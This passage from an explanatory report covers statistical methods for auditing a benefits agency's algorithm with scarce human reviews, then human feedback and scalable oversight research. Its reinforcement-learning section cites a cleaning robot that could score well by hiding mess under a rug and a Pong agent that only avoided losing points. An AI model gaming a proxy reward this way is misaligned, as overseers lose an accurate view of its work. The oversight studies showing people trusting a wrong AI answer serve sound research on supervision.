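The agency has a prediction for every file, and it can use these predictions to learn more from a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method. The auditor averages the predictions over all cases, then adds the average difference between the known answers and the predictions in a random sample.

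Suppose the algorithm's stated chances of error average 5% across group B. In a random sample of 384 files, supervisors find that 10.4% of decisions are wrong, while the stated chances for those files average 5.4%. The algorithm understated its errors in the sample by 5 percentage points, so adding 5 points to the group's 5% average gives an estimate of 10% for the whole group. This estimate is slightly below the sample's 10.4% because the sample happened to contain riskier files than the group as a whole.

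The method works with any algorithm, including a biased one, because the random sample corrects the predictions. Better predictions give a more precise result. If they explained 30% of the variation in errors, about 270 reviews would give the same precision as 384. The agency would save no reviews if the predictions explained none of the variation.

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed a related method for comparing groups. Within each group, it uses the reviewed cases to learn how the algorithm's score and other recorded information relate to the right answer, then estimates answers for the unreviewed cases. In one audit of health records and one of medical images, this cut the variance by about half compared with using the reviewed cases alone, about as much as doubling the number of reviews would. This can save reviewers considerable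 time in medicine, where labelling one image takes 2 to 15 minutes.

In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) combined a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones to measure fairness. Gao and Gronsbell warn that this earlier method relies on assumptions about the shape of the data and can give precise but wrong results when those assumptions are false. Their own method needs the cases for labelling to be chosen at random, so the agency could not use the files from its targeted queue.

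*Active sampling* drops the requirement that every file be equally likely to be chosen. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a higher chance of selection to cases where the prediction is likely to be far off, and then correct for the uneven selection. For N applications, the estimated error rate is

(1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ)·sᵢ/πᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the stated chance of error in case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. sᵢ is 1 if someone reviewed the case and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that the case was chosen for review. A reviewed case that had a one in ten chance of being chosen therefore counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar cases that nobody reviewed. If every case has the same chance of being chosen, this is prediction-powered inference.

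Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey of Americans after the 2020 election, estimating how many approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. Active sampling needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary random survey of the same precision, and around 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. Most of the saving therefore came from using predictions rather than from choosing whom to ask. Choosing the cases mattered more in an analysis of age and income in census data, where it required over 60% fewer answers than random choice.

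These savings depend on how well the algorithm's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose it has high confidence in its decision on a file in group B and gives the file a one in 1,000 chance of selection. If an auditor draws the file and finds a mistake, it counts as about 1,000 mistakes, which adds 5 percentage points to the estimated error rate of a group of 20,000. If auditors draw no files with high-confidence mistakes, the estimate is too low.

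Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. When they trained a model on very little survey data, active sampling did worse than random sampling. They propose mixing the two, relying more on random choice when the algorithm's uncertainty estimates are poor. With large samples and good estimates of where the errors lie, the mixture is never worse than either method alone. If the agency chose half of its 384 files at random, the same surprising mistake would add only about half a point.

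An auditor may also want to check the results as they come in and stop once they are precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval does not allow this, because repeated checks give the auditor more chances to stop on a fluke. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines actively choosing cases for human review with intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks. When the predictions were miscalibrated in a simple way, its method needed fewer human answers than the comparison methods to reach the desired precision.

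### Choosing cases to learn from

Retraining on one answer can improve thousands of later decisions. In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses the cases whose answers it will learn from. Suppose it has to find an income limit between £0 and £1,024 a week. If each question is about the middle of the remaining range, ten answers locate the limit to the nearest pound, whereas randomly chosen applicants would require about a thousand. According to MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, the error in simple problems like this shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ after n answers with active learning, and to 1/n with random choice.

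Real applications have no single dividing line, so systems use rougher rules. The most common is to ask about the case where the model's confidence is lowest. This can waste questions on files that nobody could decide, such as the incomplete accounts in the earlier example. Another is to train several models and ask about cases where they disagree, since more data might resolve the disagreement. Retraining a large model after every answer takes too much computation, so in practice a system asks about a batch of cases at once. It also has to vary the cases in each batch, or many of its questions may be nearly identical.

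*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes how Google used active learning to classify unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large collection of examples, and software groups similar ones to find where the "safe" and "unsafe" labels overlap. Experts label only these confusing examples, the developers retrain the model on the answers, and the cycle repeats. PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x* reports that experiments improved agreement with experts by up to 65% while cutting the training data from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500. This is a reduction of more than 200-fold, but far less than the 10,000-fold in the title.

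### Why overrides are a skewed training set

A benefits agency that wants to retrain its algorithm already has answers in its record of overrides and confirmations, but only for cases that the deferral rule selected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is one of many attempts to draw sound conclusions despite it.

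If the agency knows how likely each file was to reach a supervisor, it can give more weight to the kinds of file that rarely did, but weighting can't make up for files that had no chance of reaching one. The 1,000 applicants a year who have worked only abroad never enter the targeted queue, so an algorithm retrained on that queue will keep refusing them. Supervisors' answers about them come only from random reviews, for the reasons given in "Asking when the algorithm is unsure".

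The answers also contain the supervisors' own mistakes. In the targeted queue, supervisors miss 1,040 of the 2,600 wrong decisions and wrongly change 148 correct ones, so 12% of the 10,000 stored answers are wrong. If supervisors do worse on group B, with d = 0.4 and h = 0.05, then 18% of group B's answers are wrong, compared with 12% of group A's. Retraining on these answers carries the difference into decisions that no supervisor reviews. It may also make the algorithm more confident about group B, so that it refers fewer of these applicants to supervisors and collects fewer corrections.

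Random reviews can break this circle, as long as the agency follows up on the results. Suppose they reveal wrongful refusals among applicants who have worked only abroad, and the agency reviews another 200 of these files, which takes 50 hours. If the supervisors judge every file correctly, they will find that 190 of the 200 applicants are eligible. An algorithm that learned this and approved the whole group would make 950 fewer wrongful refusals a year and 50 more wrongful approvals. For comparison, 2,500 hours on the targeted queue removes a net 1,412 errors, and the agency has to repeat that work every year.

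The new answers won't have this effect if the agency just adds them to the old ones. If officials approved 9.5% of 5,000 past files of this kind, the 190 new approvals would raise the recorded approval rate only to 12.8%. The agency has to remove the discredited decisions or give them much less weight. If supervisors correct only 60% of the wrongful refusals, the new files alone will show about 57% of these applicants as eligible. The retrained algorithm would then make low-confidence predictions about them and send their files to supervisors, which is still better than refusing them.

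Errors about small groups remain the hardest to correct. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) tested a system that deliberately gathers some cases its current rule would exclude, within limits, to correct its estimates for each group. The biases shrank over time on American income data. But one part of the disadvantaged group had only 1,080 records, and the estimate for that part was still wrong when the records ran out.

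### Checking the supervisors

Since supervisors' answers can affect so many later decisions, the agency needs to know how good those answers are. One way to check is to plant files with known answers, called seeded cases. With the 200 suggested earlier, the agency could measure an overall d of 0.6 to within about 7 points. If those files were split between five supervisors, it could measure each person's d only to within about 15 points, which is too imprecise to rank them fairly. But with 100 files from each group, it could detect a drop in d from 0.6 for group A to 0.4 for group B.

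Measuring h takes more files because harmful overrides are rare. If h is 2%, estimating it to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 seeded cases with correct proposals, or almost 190 hours of review. The known answers also have to come from a source other than past officials, such as appeals or a panel that has examined the applicant's situation closely.

When two supervisors decide the same file separately, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answer. A majority vote among three would raise d from 0.6 to 0.65 and cut h from 2% to about 0.1%, if they made their mistakes independently. Three reviews per file would leave two-thirds of the queue unread, so this is a poor use of time for ordinary cases, but it makes more sense for answers that the agency will use in audits or retraining. Adding voters doesn't help when supervisors share a prejudice,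 because they will agree on the same wrong answer.

The agency could also re-examine a sample of finished reviews. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit of labels people have already submitted. In a test on data from Kenya, the system started with an 80% probability that each submitted label was correct, then updated its estimates as auditors verified more labels. Wrong estimates make such an audit slower but do not invalidate its result.

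### Teaching a system what people want

Developers can also use human answers to set a system's goal. In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, a number that developers normally calculate with a formula. For many goals, nobody can write such a formula, so a person has to judge the results, and the system may need far more judgments than anyone has time to give.

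*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called this problem *scalable oversight* and treated it as learning with limited supervision. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of the robot's success would be how happy the user is after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody will do that after every cleaning. The robot has to rely mostly on easily checked signals, such as whether it can see any dirt, and it can score well on these by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper suggests giving the robot a few detailed evaluations, perhaps at moments it chooses, and having it learn from them when the easily checked signals can be trusted.

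Feedback on a system's own output takes up especially large amounts of people's time because it goes out of date as the system changes and produces new kinds of answer that nobody has rated. Developers can reduce this work by training a second model to predict people's ratings and letting the main system learn from the predictions. They can also ask people only about the most informative outputs, and use data that takes less effort to collect where they have it. Comparing two outputs is often better than scoring one, since a score of eight out of ten may mean something different once the system has improved.

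Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put several of these ideas together. People watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A reward model learned to predict their choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

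exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model gives two clips rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. The robot then practised using the reward model's scores, and people compared clips of its latest attempts.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers had no ready-made reward for backflips. On eight standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training with the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

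The system showed people the pairs of clips on which three versions of the reward model disagreed most. In some tasks, this form of active learning worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Collecting all the feedback at the start did more damage. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. An agency that retrained its algorithm once and then stopped collecting answers would run a similar risk.

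### When helping the supervisor only seems to work

People can easily compare clips, but they may not be able to judge a legal argument or a long computer program. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. They gave participants an unreliable AI assistant and hard questions, some on specialist knowledge and some on long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants who could chat with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

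In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for part of this result. On the knowledge questions, people did best when they did not talk to the assistant. When they did, they sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. This suggests people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's.

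That strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, without any real checking. Suppose a person knows half the answers and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly, for a score of 62.5% alone. If the assistant is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the two together score 85%. But the person has not caught a single mistake on the questions they couldn't answer themselves, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for. The story questions showed no such pattern, so the reanalysis does not explain the whole benefit.

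Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how confident they were in each of two possible answers, saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

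Participants with guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Hours of research therefore left participants no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer.

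An average can make growing confidence in GPT-4's answers look like progress. Because GPT-4 was usually right, participants who trusted its answers more also tended to become more confident in the correct answers. The odds they gave the correct answers roughly tripled between their first and final estimates. Bridgers (2024) warns of the same mistake in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind. The benefits agency can avoid it by measuring d and h separately.

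The participants were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about more elaborate methods. Benefits supervisors have more relevant knowledge, but they could still make the same mistake. For example, if someone who has worked abroad is refused benefits, a supervisor who checks the employment register will find nothing that contradicts the refusal.

### Giving people evidence instead of answers

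Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had more success by choosing both which cases people saw and how the AI helped. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times, and they measured its confidence by the share of those ratings that agreed.

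| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| Same, but people also saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 71.3% of the time, so sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy. This applies the deferral rule described earlier to checking AI output. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may slightly inflate the result.

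They then compared nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Only one raised people's average accuracy by a statistically significant amount, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

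Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments from the AI, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor misled people. For the agency, this fairly directly supports showing the payslips and register entries beside a question without the proposed decision, at least for files where the algorithm is unsure.

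In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, one person working alone was right 82.7% of the time. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. Sending uncertain sentences to people still helped, and accuracy reached 90.3%. Practice may explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% in the table, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

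AI companies may not yet use such methods to supervise their most advanced models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Jain and colleagues expect the research to become harder as AI improves. They could measure accuracy only by comparing each rating with an answer from more careful human raters, so where people cannot supply a trustworthy answer, nobody can tell whether the help is working.
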